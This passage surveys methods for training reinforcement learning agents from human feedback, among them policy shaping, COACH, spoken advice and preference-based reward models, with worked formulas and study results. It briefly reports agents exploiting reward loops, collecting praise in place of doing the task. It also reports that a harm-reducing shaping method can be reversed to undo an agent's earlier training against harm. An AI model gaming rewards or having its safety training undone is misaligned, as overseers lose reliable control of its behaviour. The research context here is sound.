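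The comparison favours Advise because it received the true value of C in every condition, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have done better with poorer feedback, and they tested this for action biasing by varying the number of points that a label was worth. In Pac-Man with moderate feedback, an agent using 1,000 points per label beat the unaided agent. When the feedback was less consistent, the same value made the agent perform far worse than the unaided one, and the best value was zero. The best number of points per label therefore depends on how reliable the teacher is, which Advise represents directly.

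With reward shaping, praise could also trap the agent in a loop. In Frogger this could happen whenever a label was worth more than 1 point and feedback was sparse or inconsistent, so the researchers kept the value at 1. In Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost came near and drove it away.

The researchers tested whether the settings would carry over to a larger version of Frogger, with 6 by 6 cells and four cars. Here they built the teacher automatically, by training Bayesian Q-learning 500 times for 50,000 episodes and taking the highest-valued action in each of the 33,360 states it came across. With moderate feedback, Advise still learned faster than the unaided agent, while the other three methods had almost no effect. In those methods, the influence of feedback faded at a rate suited to the small grid, long before the agent had learned the large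 one. Slower fading would probably have fixed this, but someone would have had to find the new rate by trial and error. Advise needed no change because C describes the teacher and doesn't depend on the size of the task.

### When the estimate of C is wrong

Nobody knows a real teacher's C exactly, so the agent has to use an estimate. Griffith and colleagues kept the teacher at C = 0.8 and L = 0.5 but set the agent's estimate of C to 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. At 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as without a teacher. At 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value.

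If Advise weighed the teacher's feedback and the agent's own experience perfectly, the correct value for the teacher's reliability would be hard to beat. A likely explanation is that the agent is overconfident in its own experience, and exaggerating the teacher's reliability can restore the balance. Bayesian Q-learning only approximates the agent's uncertainty and tends to settle on an action too soon, so the researchers had already added an exploration setting and tuned it by hand for each game. Advise removes the need to convert labels into reward, but it still relies on a well-calibrated learner.

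Overestimating C is still risky. As C approaches 1, the ratio C / (1 − C) grows without limit, and a single mistaken label can rule out the best action until a later label cancels it. Griffith and colleagues warn that too high an estimate can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. They recommend using the closest overestimate of C, although in the short version of the paper they advise getting as close as possible to the true value.

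Larger errors in the agent's estimate of C do more harm. Yamagata and colleagues ran the same small Pac-Man game with the estimate fixed at 0.8 while varying the teacher's real consistency, and found that the mismatch severely affected learning. When the real C is 0.2, for instance, 80% of the teacher's labels are wrong, but the agent assumes that 80% are right. They address this by estimating C during training.

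### Are the labels still values?

In the published NIPS reviews of *Policy Shaping*, one reviewer objected that Advise subtracts "wrong" labels from "right" ones, and so turns them into values after all. Griffith and colleagues replied that this difference, Δ, is a value only in the sense that it determines how likely an action is. It never enters the Q-values and does not measure future reward.

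Policy shaping answers the part of the objection that matters for loops. As with TAMER, feedback doesn't add up to a total that the agent could increase by stepping back and collecting more praise. Bahrpeyma (2026) likewise classifies policy shaping as guidance that acts on the policy, not as added reward.

Even so, Advise is not far from action biasing. Suppose the agent chose its actions by softmax, with probabilities proportional to e^Q. Multiplying by the label weights would then give

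e^(Q + Δ ln(C / (1 − C)))

which is the same as adding a bonus to the Q-value at the moment of choice. For C = 0.8 the bonus is about 1.39 per net label. In their reply, Griffith and colleagues themselves call action biasing the most similar method in principle. What they contributed is a reason for the size of the bonus, together with a learner whose probabilities express how sure it is. That second part also answers the same reviewer's complaint that multiplication gives both sources equal weight. An uncertain source spreads its probability evenly and so has little influence on the product.

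The reviewer also thought that "action shaping" would be a better name, since the teacher judges single actions and never a whole policy. "Policy shaping" is formally defensible, because a policy is just a set of probabilities for the actions in each state. But the objection reflects a practical limit, since a label changes the policy in only one state and the agent learns nothing from it about other states, even one that differs by a single cell.

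Another reviewer asked about teachers who are deliberately inconsistent. For example, someone training a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early labels would guide exploration and that the agent's own learning would take over once those labels stopped. That works if the environment rewards pulling the chain, but the old approval for touching it still counts in full until experience outweighs it or the teacher starts pressing "wrong".

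The same reviewer wanted to see experiments with feedback on fewer than 1 percent of actions. The lowest rate tested was 10 percent. Cobot's users reacted to about 5 percent of its actions and the Deep TAMER trainers to about 4 percent, so even the condition with infrequent feedback used more frequent feedback than those people gave.

### Labels in large state spaces

Counting labels for each state doesn't work when the agent rarely sees the same state twice. A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so nearly every net count would stay at zero and the formula would return 0.5. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (2021), Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the count with a neural network. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, takes a state and estimates separately the probability that each action is optimal. Several actions can be optimal at once, as in the formula for single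 actions.

The network has to learn from labels that may be wrong. Let y be its estimate that an action is optimal. If the teacher's consistency is C, the probability of hearing "right" is

y C + (1 − y)(1 − C)

and the probability of hearing "wrong" is 1 minus this. Training adjusts the network to make the labels it received as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of these probabilities. Suppose y = 0.9 and the teacher says "wrong". With C = 1 the label has a probability of 0.1 and the penalty is 2.30. With C = 0.75 the probability is 0.3 and the penalty is 1.20, so the network gives the disagreement less weight. At C = 0.5 every label has a probability of 0.5 whatever the network predicts, and it learns nothing.

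A network can still overfit to bad labels. Wei and colleagues therefore force its outputs into a range around 0.5, which starts as 0 to 1 and narrows over time. When the range has shrunk to between 0.25 and 0.75, the labels can favour one action over another by a factor of three at most. The method multiplies these outputs by the action probabilities of an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network. The narrowing reintroduces a hand-set rate at which the labels' influence fades, which Advise did not need.

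The test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that must move its tip to a target. The arm could turn either joint in either direction or do nothing, and earned a reward only when its tip was very close to the target. A previously trained DQN acted as the teacher and approved any action whose Q-value was within 2.5 percent of the best. It gave feedback only for the first 10,000 steps, or 200 attempts at the task. The researchers flipped 0, 25 or 40 percent of its labels at random, and gave Deep Policy Shaping the true error rate each time. They compared it with a plain DQN and with DQN-TAMER, which combines Q-values with predicted approval and does not account for errors in the feedback.

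They measured the area under each learning curve for the best of ten settings per method, then averaged it over 100 random settings. They included the average because someone training a robot by hand can't practically repeat the training many times to find good settings. The table gives the gain or loss compared with the plain DQN.

| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping, best setting | DQN-TAMER, best setting | Deep Policy Shaping, average setting | DQN-TAMER, average setting |
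|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35% | +25% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +15% | +1% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | +11% | −2% | −6% |

With average settings and perfect labels, Deep Policy Shaping was significantly better than both alternatives. With 75 percent correct labels, its lead over DQN-TAMER was significant only at the best settings, and even there the overall test across the three methods narrowly missed significance. With 60 percent correct labels, it did not differ significantly from either method, so using it with a poor teacher does little harm. It is less certain how much the correction for errors contributes, because the benefit at average settings was largest and clearest with perfect labels, when there were no errors to correct.

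Labels can also carry over from one task to another. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, applied policy shaping to agents that had already finished training on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which people have marked choices that involve killing, deception and other harms. They trained classifiers to recognise these harms in one set of games, and used the predictions to steer agents in ten others without retraining them. They also averaged the two policies instead of multiplying them:

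π = (1 − α) π_R + α π_F

The choice between averaging and multiplying the policies matters when the sources disagree. In the coffee example, the arm has a 26 percent chance of passing over the laptop if it averages the policies with α = 0.5, and a 3 percent chance if it multiplies them. Averaging cannot rule out an action that one source favours, but it gives the designer a simple way to control the balance between the sources.

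At α = 0.5, ethical violations fell from 162 to 100 on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 100. The agents' points fell from 30 percent of the possible total to 16 percent. An earlier method that penalises harmful actions during training reached 106 violations and kept 28 percent of the points. Shaping the finished agents therefore avoided retraining but nearly halved their points, with only slightly fewer violations than the earlier method. Mujtaba and colleagues also showed that the same procedure can undo earlier training against harm by rewarding the choices it normally discourages.

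### Advice with stated uncertainty

Advise uses a single C for everything the teacher says, but people are surer of some judgements than of others. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary probability cannot express this difference, because an adviser who knows nothing about a situation and one who knows that the chances are even must both answer 0.5. They instead use subjective logic, in which an opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with b + d + u = 1.

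In Dagenais and David's 2025 version, the adviser rates places instead of actions. The test is Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The adviser scores a cell from −2 to +2, and the program applies that score to every action that leads into the cell. With u = 0.5, a score of +2 for the goal becomes an opinion with b = 0.5 and d = 0. An untrained agent gives each of the four possible moves a probability of 0.25. Merging this with the opinion raises the probability of the move towards the goal to 0.4, which becomes 0.35 after rescaling so that the four probabilities add up to 1.

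The rule for merging looks quite different from Advise, but it simplifies. The program treats the agent's own probabilities as having no uncertainty, and in that case the opinion multiplies the odds of the action by

(b + u) / (d + u)

This ratio replaces C / (1 − C), so each piece of advice can have its own reliability. In the example the ratio is 2, so the advice counts as much as one "right" from a teacher with C = 0.67. An adviser who declares complete uncertainty has b = d = 0 and a ratio of 1, which leaves the policy unchanged. An adviser who answers 0.5 with full confidence also has a ratio of 1, so the difference between ignorance and even odds does not affect the agent.

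Dagenais and David ran 10,000 episodes on a 12-by-12 grid in which a fifth of the cells were holes. The agent earned a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal. One of the two researchers acted as the adviser, who could see the whole map and gave all the advice before training began. The researchers then set the uncertainty themselves. Without advice, the agent collected an average total reward of 698 per run over 30 runs.

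| Uncertainty u | Advice on 10% of cells | Advice on 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

The improvement over the unadvised agent was statistically significant up to u = 0.4, but not from 0.6. Advice on 5 percent of the grid covers only about seven cells, so a few well-informed hints help a great deal in this task. With u = 0, a score of −2 sets the probability of stepping into a hole to zero, which probably explains much of the effect.

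The experiment provides less evidence about uncertainty. The adviser knew the whole map at every level of u, so raising u only made the agent discount good advice, and the agent did best when it didn't discount the advice at all. Stated uncertainty should be most useful when advisers are wrong more often about the things they feel unsure of. Testing that would require advisers who make mistakes and set their own u.

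## How do people give feedback, and does policy shaping cope with it?

Advise assumes that every label judges the agent's last action, that the teacher is equally reliable throughout, and that a lack of feedback carries no information. Human teachers often break these assumptions, but in ways regular enough for an algorithm to account for.

### Praise for what comes next

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. Sophie learned by ordinary Q-learning in a task with about 10,000 states. The teacher could send her a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse, and could attach the reward to an object by clicking it. The algorithm ignored which object the teacher had clicked, but the researchers recorded the clicks to see what the teacher was thinking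 of.

The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it stood on the shelf in front of Sophie. There was nothing to praise about an empty bowl on a shelf, so the reward must have meant "use this next". Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. The algorithm credited all these rewards to her last action. Advise would make the same mistake and count a "right" for the wrong action.

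About 70 percent of the rewards were positive, and most people praised more than they punished even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. The researchers suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, or may have given up on punishment because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it. People also gave more rewards per action as training went on, whereas Cobot's users lost interest. In interviews, some of Sophie's teachers said they had realised their feedback was working. But the settings differ a good deal. Sophie's teachers came to a laboratory for one session and earned more if she learned the task, while Cobot's users were free to leave.

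All but one of the 18 succeeded in teaching the task. In follow-up experiments published in 2008 and summarised by MacQuarrie (2012), Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface. When people had a separate way to point Sophie towards an object, she needed 39 percent fewer actions to learn. When they could direct a reward at Sophie herself, praise and punishment became more balanced. In another version, she undid her last action when punished, and teachers felt more heard and she learned faster. Adding a separate channel for guidance seems easier than designing an algorithm that has to guess which rewards were advice.

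### Reward as a message

A teacher who hands out treats might be setting up incentives or communicating which actions are correct. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to distinguish the two. A teacher who is setting up incentives should avoid rewarding a learner for going round in circles, while one who is communicating has no reason to avoid this.

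In the task, a virtual dog on a 3 by 3 grid had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Thirty-six of them rewarded at least one loop. A loop that included punishments counted only if the dog would find it worthwhile, given that person's own view of how dogs weigh scoldings against treats. On average, one six-step loop through the garden and back to the start earned the dog 1.20. Replacing the scale with purely physical rewards and punishments, or with purely verbal ones, made no detectable difference.

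People might still correct such loops once they saw a dog exploit them. In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one learner for ten rounds. Four of the six types of learner treated feedback as reward to maximise, while the other two treated it as evidence about the policy the teacher had in mind. One of these two started by giving equal probability to all 2,592 possible policies for the eight squares outside the house, then updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each response.

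All six types of learner came to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence reliably went into the house. The reward maximisers collected treats on the path instead, and their teachers did not cut the treats to stop them. Learners that planned ahead, and so could exploit the treats best, received slightly more. A simulated teacher that reserved the large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards could teach all six types, so the task itself was not too hard. The same contrast appeared when 180 more people taught dogs that never explored at random, and again when the learner was a child.

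Some of these teachers may have noticed the problem without knowing how to fix it, so their behaviour does not prove what they believed about the learner. But it is strong evidence that an algorithm should treat human feedback as information, as policy shaping does. *Punishment*, a study of how people influence one another, similarly found that people expected a punishment that sent a message without causing the recipient any loss to work as well as one that caused a loss.

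People mean different things by their feedback. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 response patterns from the first experiment and found that 15 people had rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, much as Advise assumes. Another 16 had rewarded any step onto a path square, even in the wrong direction, possibly to teach "stay on the path" before the rest of the task. Advise would treat their praise for walking backwards as evidence that walking backwards is the best action. No single value of C describes such a teacher well, because the errors are concentrated on particular moves.

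### Policy shaping with 26 teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the method on labels from real people. Their 26 volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes and then judged videos of the game, pressing one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused after each move, so it was clear which action each key press referred to. The researchers had played the recorded games themselves, and everyone judged the same ones, so differences in the results had to come from the labels.

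The researchers then gave each person's labels to a Q-learning agent, which played 1,000 games on the same board. They set C to 0.7 for everybody and used the version of the formula that evaluates each action separately. They compared the results with those from a script built from one policy that always won. The script approved an action if its policy would have chosen the same one, disapproved if not, and gave no feedback in situations the policy had never met in training. The scores are averages over the 1,000 games.

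| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Script | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Human labels improved the score by twice as much as the script's on board 2 and more than three times as much on board 3, although the researchers had expected people to do worse than the script. When they looked at individual judgements, they found that the script had marked moves as bad if they led to a win by a different route from its own, while people approved of several ways to win. The script was reliable only where a single move made sense, such as the one escape from a ghost.

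Griffith and colleagues had adjusted their rewards to avoid this problem. Without that adjustment, a teacher who approves only one best action wrongly rejects the other good ones. So the result reflects how narrow this script was as much as how skilled the volunteers were, and a script that approved every winning move might well have matched them.

The published margins of error are too small because they were calculated as if 30 training runs with the same person's labels were 30 independent results. Treating each person as one result would give margins of roughly 6 points on board 2 and 22 on board 3 at worst. The advantage over the script holds on both boards even with these wider margins.

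A more serious limitation is that the volunteers did not teach the agent while it was learning. It received all their labels before its first game, so they could not grow impatient with its mistakes, praise it for improving or stop once it was good enough. The experiment therefore cannot show how well the method works when the teacher reacts to the learner. It does show that ordinary people's judgements of actions are good enough for policy shaping, even when the algorithm uses a rough guess at how reliable those judgements are.

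### What silence means

The volunteers gave no label for about 30 percent of the actions. To find out what they meant, Cederborg and colleagues showed them the videos again with new instructions, mirroring the images so that the volunteers would not recognise them. The researchers told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it had made no mistake. They asked this half to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move. The other half received the opposite instructions.

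Telling people that silence meant "good" made their labels less useful, and the scores on both boards fell to about the level of the script. This is probably because these teachers showed some of their approval by staying silent, and Advise learns nothing from silence by default. Telling people that silence meant "bad" hardly changed the scores. With only 13 people in each half, the difference on board 3 is less certain than it looks in the table.

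The researchers also changed how the agent interpreted silence, using the labels from the open instructions. Counting silence as "good" improved learning on both boards. It even helped when the teachers had been following the instruction that silence meant "bad".

The videos showed mostly good actions, which may explain this result more simply than the idea that people are naturally silent when they are content. In a further test, the agent did significantly better when every action in the videos was labelled "good" than when every action was labelled "bad". People who could play Pac-Man had chosen those actions, whereas an agent moving at random almost always dies, so copying anything in the videos helped. With C = 0.7, counting silence as one "right" gives an action a probability of 0.7 of being good, while an action that never appeared in the videos stays at 0.5. If the videos had shown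 a beginner playing badly, the same rule would have led the agent to favour the beginner's mistakes. Cederborg and colleagues accept that they would need tasks with a different mix of good and bad actions to tell the two explanations apart.

Loftin and colleagues took another approach and let the learner work out what a particular teacher's silence means. Their method is SABL, short for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning. As MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe it, SABL treats labels as probabilistic evidence about a policy, as Advise does, but adds parameters for how often the trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. Let m be the probability that the teacher stays silent after judging an action right, and n the probability of silence after judging it wrong. Then

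P(silence | action is right) = C m + (1 − C) n

P(silence | action is wrong) = C n + (1 − C) m

A teacher with C = 0.8 might praise nine out of ten actions that seem right but punish only one in ten that seem wrong, so m = 0.1 and n = 0.9. Silence then has a probability of 0.26 after a right action and 0.74 after a wrong one, so it multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about 2.8, compared with 4 for an explicit "wrong". For a teacher with the opposite habit, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right. If m and n are equal, silence gives no information about the action, as Advise assumes.

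The learner can estimate m and n during training. Once the explicit labels make one policy look likely, the learner can also see which of that policy's actions the teacher tends to leave unlabeled. This fits Cederborg and colleagues' suggestion that agents should interpret silence separately for each teacher. The estimation works less well if the teacher's habits change during training, for instance from fatigue.

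### Feedback that depends on the agent's progress

A teacher might praise a mediocre attempt from a beginner but criticize the same attempt from an expert. MacGlashan and colleagues looked for this effect with another virtual dog. They told online participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing a forbidden area, and showed them examples. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden area but was longer than necessary.

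The participants rated the first step of that round on a scale from −50 to +50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The action was identical in all three groups, but the average rating changed sign depending on how the dog had behaved before. The researchers had labelled the dogs in advance, which probably strengthened the effect.

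These people raised their standards without being told to, like the rat trainer in the NIPS review. This is a problem for Advise, because early praise for a mediocre action keeps counting in the action's favor until later criticism cancels it.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

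A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average of these Q-values, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each action. Suppose the coffee arm can pass over the laptop, squeeze past its edge or take a wide detour, with Q-values of 0, 6 and 10. For simplicity, these values stay fixed while the policy changes. Early on, the arm passes over the laptop 90 percent of the time, and later it takes the detour 90 percent of the time. In both cases, it takes each of the other two actions 5 percent of the time.

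| Action | Q-value | Advantage early on (V = 0.8) | Advantage later (V = 9.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass over | 0 | −0.8 | −9.3 |
| Squeeze past | 6 | +5.2 | −3.3 |
| Wide detour | 10 | +9.2 | +0.7 |

Squeezing past the edge at first deserves praise but later counts as wrong, as the "alright" route did for the dogs. The detour's advantage shrinks towards zero as the arm adopts it, so a teacher whose feedback follows this pattern gradually stops praising what the agent has learned.

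People's feedback only partly matches this pattern. The dog that stayed alright received the lowest average rating of all, −18.3. It should have received a rating near zero, with a lower one for a dog that went from good to alright. Ho and colleagues also found that praise fades more slowly than the theory predicts. After a dog had performed perfectly for seven rounds, people still gave it about 0.43 out of a maximum of 1 for each correct step along the path.

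### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built the algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It modifies a common kind of reinforcement learning in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how good each state is. After every step, the critic computes how much better or worse the result was than its estimate. On average, this difference equals the advantage of the action, and the actor uses it to adjust its probabilities. If people already give feedback that resembles the advantage, the agent doesn't need a critic. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes COACH as replacing the critic with the human.

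The update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, f is the feedback, α is the learning rate and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. The agent tries common actions more often and so receives more feedback on them. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for this.

Suppose the policy has one preference per action and turns the preferences into probabilities by softmax. The coffee arm starts with the early policy, happens to squeeze past the laptop, and receives +1. With α = 0.5, the preference for squeezing past rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.475, while the preference for passing over falls by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the preference for the detour falls by 0.025. The probability of squeezing past rises from 5 to 11 percent, and the probability of passing over falls from 90 to 82 percent. If the teacher later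 criticizes squeezing past, the same rule lowers its probability again, because COACH doesn't add up past praise that new criticism would first have to cancel.

The researchers show that the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average. The result also holds if the teacher adds the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state, so a generally generous teacher does no harm in principle. But to give exactly this feedback, the teacher would have to know the agent's action probabilities, and a person can only estimate them by watching the agent.

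The argument covers the basic update, but the real-time version adds eligibility traces, running records of recent actions that let one key press affect several of them. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed that COACH can behave suboptimally whether feedback is based on the target policy, the reward or the advantage. They proved that a modified algorithm, episodic COACH, converges for all three kinds of feedback. This matters because a designer can't be sure which kind a new teacher will give.

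MacGlashan and colleagues tried the real-time version on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. The algorithm applied the feedback to actions from about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also applied the feedback to actions before those, giving older actions less weight. For +1 and −1, the weight halved about every half second. For +4, it decreased so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier still had about 70 percent of the full weight.

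The robot learned five behaviours, including following a ball and backing away from it, in under two minutes each. To teach it to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4 to reinforce the whole approach. The robot then drove there without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at shuttling between the ball and the cylinder.

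TAMER's failures came partly from treating feedback as a fixed quantity to predict. Suppose that many quick key presses have taught a TAMER robot to predict approval of 8 for staying still near the ball, and that it predicts 5 for driving forward near the cylinder. When both are in view, it correctly stays still, and the trainer approves with a single press worth 1. That press lowers the prediction for staying still towards 1, and once the prediction falls below 5, the praise has caused the robot to drive forward instead. MacGlashan and colleagues consistently produced this kind of failure in a scenario designed to cause it. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

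The robot trial is more a demonstration than a test of how people teach, because the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew the algorithm and used strategies that suited it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that see only raw pixels. Deep COACH still treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, but it uses a neural network for the policy and adds techniques to limit how much feedback the person must give. The researchers compared it with the original COACH and Deep TAMER in Minecraft. Deep TAMER reuses old feedback, which is harder to justify when feedback depends on the agent's current policy. If a person praised an action because it was better than what the agent used to do, that praise may no longer apply once the agent has improved.

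### Spoken advice

A teacher who knows what the agent should do next could tell it. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, built an algorithm for spoken instructions such as "go right" and compared it directly with policy shaping. The name comes from treating advice as a push. The agent follows the instruction at once and keeps following it for a set number of steps, until "friction" ends the push and ordinary reinforcement learning takes over. If the agent makes two moves a second and the designer wants advice to last 2.5 seconds, the agent follows it for five steps.

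The agent also stores the advice for every state it passes through in that time, unless it already has advice for that state. When it returns to one of these states, it follows the stored advice. New advice replaces the old, so the teacher can change her mind with one instruction. Krening and Feigh wanted the teacher's way of doing the task to survive even if another route earned more reward, whereas in policy shaping experience can eventually outweigh old labels. Such an agent would keep carrying the coffee around the laptop after the teacher had gone, but it would also keep following bad advice.

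Their test was a small maze in which the agent had to find an injured person and bring him to an exit while avoiding a radiation leak. With simulated advice, two instructions were enough for the agent to take the shortest route on its first attempt, earning a reward of 102. Four instructions led it along a safer route that took two more steps and earned a reward of 100.

Twenty-four people aged 18 to 62 then trained both kinds of agent, half starting with each. For policy shaping, they commented on the agent's moves in their own words, and a program classified each comment as positive or negative. For Newtonian Action Advice, they used only "up", "down", "left" and "right". After training each agent, they rated the experience on scales from 0 to 10.

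The advice agent earned more reward on average (p < 0.000001) and took less time to train. People found it less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input. The number of instructions or comments they gave did not differ significantly. When people explained their frustration, they mentioned feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, or waiting for it to react, and nobody mentioned reward or training time.

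Policy shaping is at a disadvantage on these points because it works through probabilities. The agent may repeat a move that the teacher has just called bad, which looks to the teacher like disobedience. Krening and Feigh had earlier found that agents that follow advice only some of the time frustrate people for this reason.

The comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm, however, because the two agents received different kinds of input. "Right" specifies one of four moves, while "that is a bad idea" leaves three open. An instruction could also cover five steps, whereas a comment covered only one action. The comment classifier was trained on film reviews and may have misclassified some comments, while the advice agent only had to recognise four words. The study does establish that asking the teacher for the next move works better than asking for feedback on the last one, in a task where the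 teacher knows the right move and can name it.

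## How does an agent learn a reward from comparisons?

For many tasks, no teacher can say which action is right. Nobody can say how hard a simulated one-legged robot should push with each joint during a backflip, and steering it through one by hand is no easier. But almost anyone who watches two attempts can say which looked more like a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a reward model fitted to such judgements of short video clips is enough to train agents on complex tasks.

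### What one answer is worth

Christiano and colleagues found that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. On simulated robots, a reward model trained to predict which of two clips had the higher true reward also did much better than one trained to predict each clip's total reward, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. In Atari games, where the program used little more than the sign of each reward, neither approach was consistently better.

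Each comparison gives the agent little information. A choice between two clips has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit, and a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Identifying one of 1,000 candidate reward functions therefore takes at least ten answers. If the agent could already predict an answer with 73 percent confidence, it learns at most 0.84 bits from it.

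Christiano and colleagues chose clips of one to two seconds. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame, and very short clips saved little time because people needed a while to understand what they were seeing.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model predicts a reward for every step of a clip, and the sum of these is the clip's predicted total. Call the totals of two clips R₁ and R₂. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns them into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

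P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

If the predicted totals are 3 and 2, the probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 73 percent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

As in Deep Policy Shaping, training minimises a negative logarithm, here called the cross-entropy loss. For each answer it is

loss = −ln P(the answer the person gave)

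The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the person prefers the second. The less likely answer also changes the model more, because it pushes on the gap between the two totals 2.7 times as hard as the likelier one. For a tie, the program averages the two losses, so training pulls the totals together.

The model learns which steps in the clips decided the answers by training on many comparisons. If clips in which the coffee arm moves the cup over the laptop keep losing, whatever else happens in them, the model can lower its loss by predicting a low reward for the steps when the cup is over the laptop.

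People also make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability P to 0.9P + 0.05. Deep Policy Shaping makes the same correction for a teacher with C = 0.95. The correction limits the loss from any single answer to about 3, so one mistaken answer cannot dominate the training.

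### The training loop of 2017

The method repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment. Its policy is random at first.
2. The program cuts clips from this behaviour and shows a person pairs of them. It considers ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which its reward models disagree most.
3. The person picks the better clip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers.
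4. Three neural networks, which form an ensemble of reward models, each train on a different random sample of the answers. The program rescales their predictions and averages them.
5. The agent treats this average as its reward and improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The steps run in parallel, so the agent doesn't wait for the person. The questions become less frequent as training goes on, but they have to continue because the agent reaches situations that the early clips didn't show. In Pong, agents whose reward model had learned only from early clips sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score.

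The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the agent. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a question, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The contractors saw less than 1 percent of what the agent did. With 700 human answers, the agents performed nearly as well on all eight robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

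Atari was harder, and the results with 5,500 human answers varied. In Qbert, the agent never learned to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers beat one trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, but the contractors approved of any progress towards passing one. In most games, human answers worked about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between human and scripted answers mean little.

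The method is most useful for behaviour that has no written reward. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 answers, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg after 800 answers. The researchers gave these answers themselves and judged the results by eye. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) estimates that about 5,000 Atari answers cost $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost $25.

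### PEBBLE: explore first, then reuse everything

The 2017 agents learned only from recent experience and then discarded it. Because the reward model kept changing, this avoided learning from outdated rewards, but it also meant they needed a great deal of experience. Their first questions were also poor, because a person has little basis for choosing between two clips of random twitching. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed both problems.

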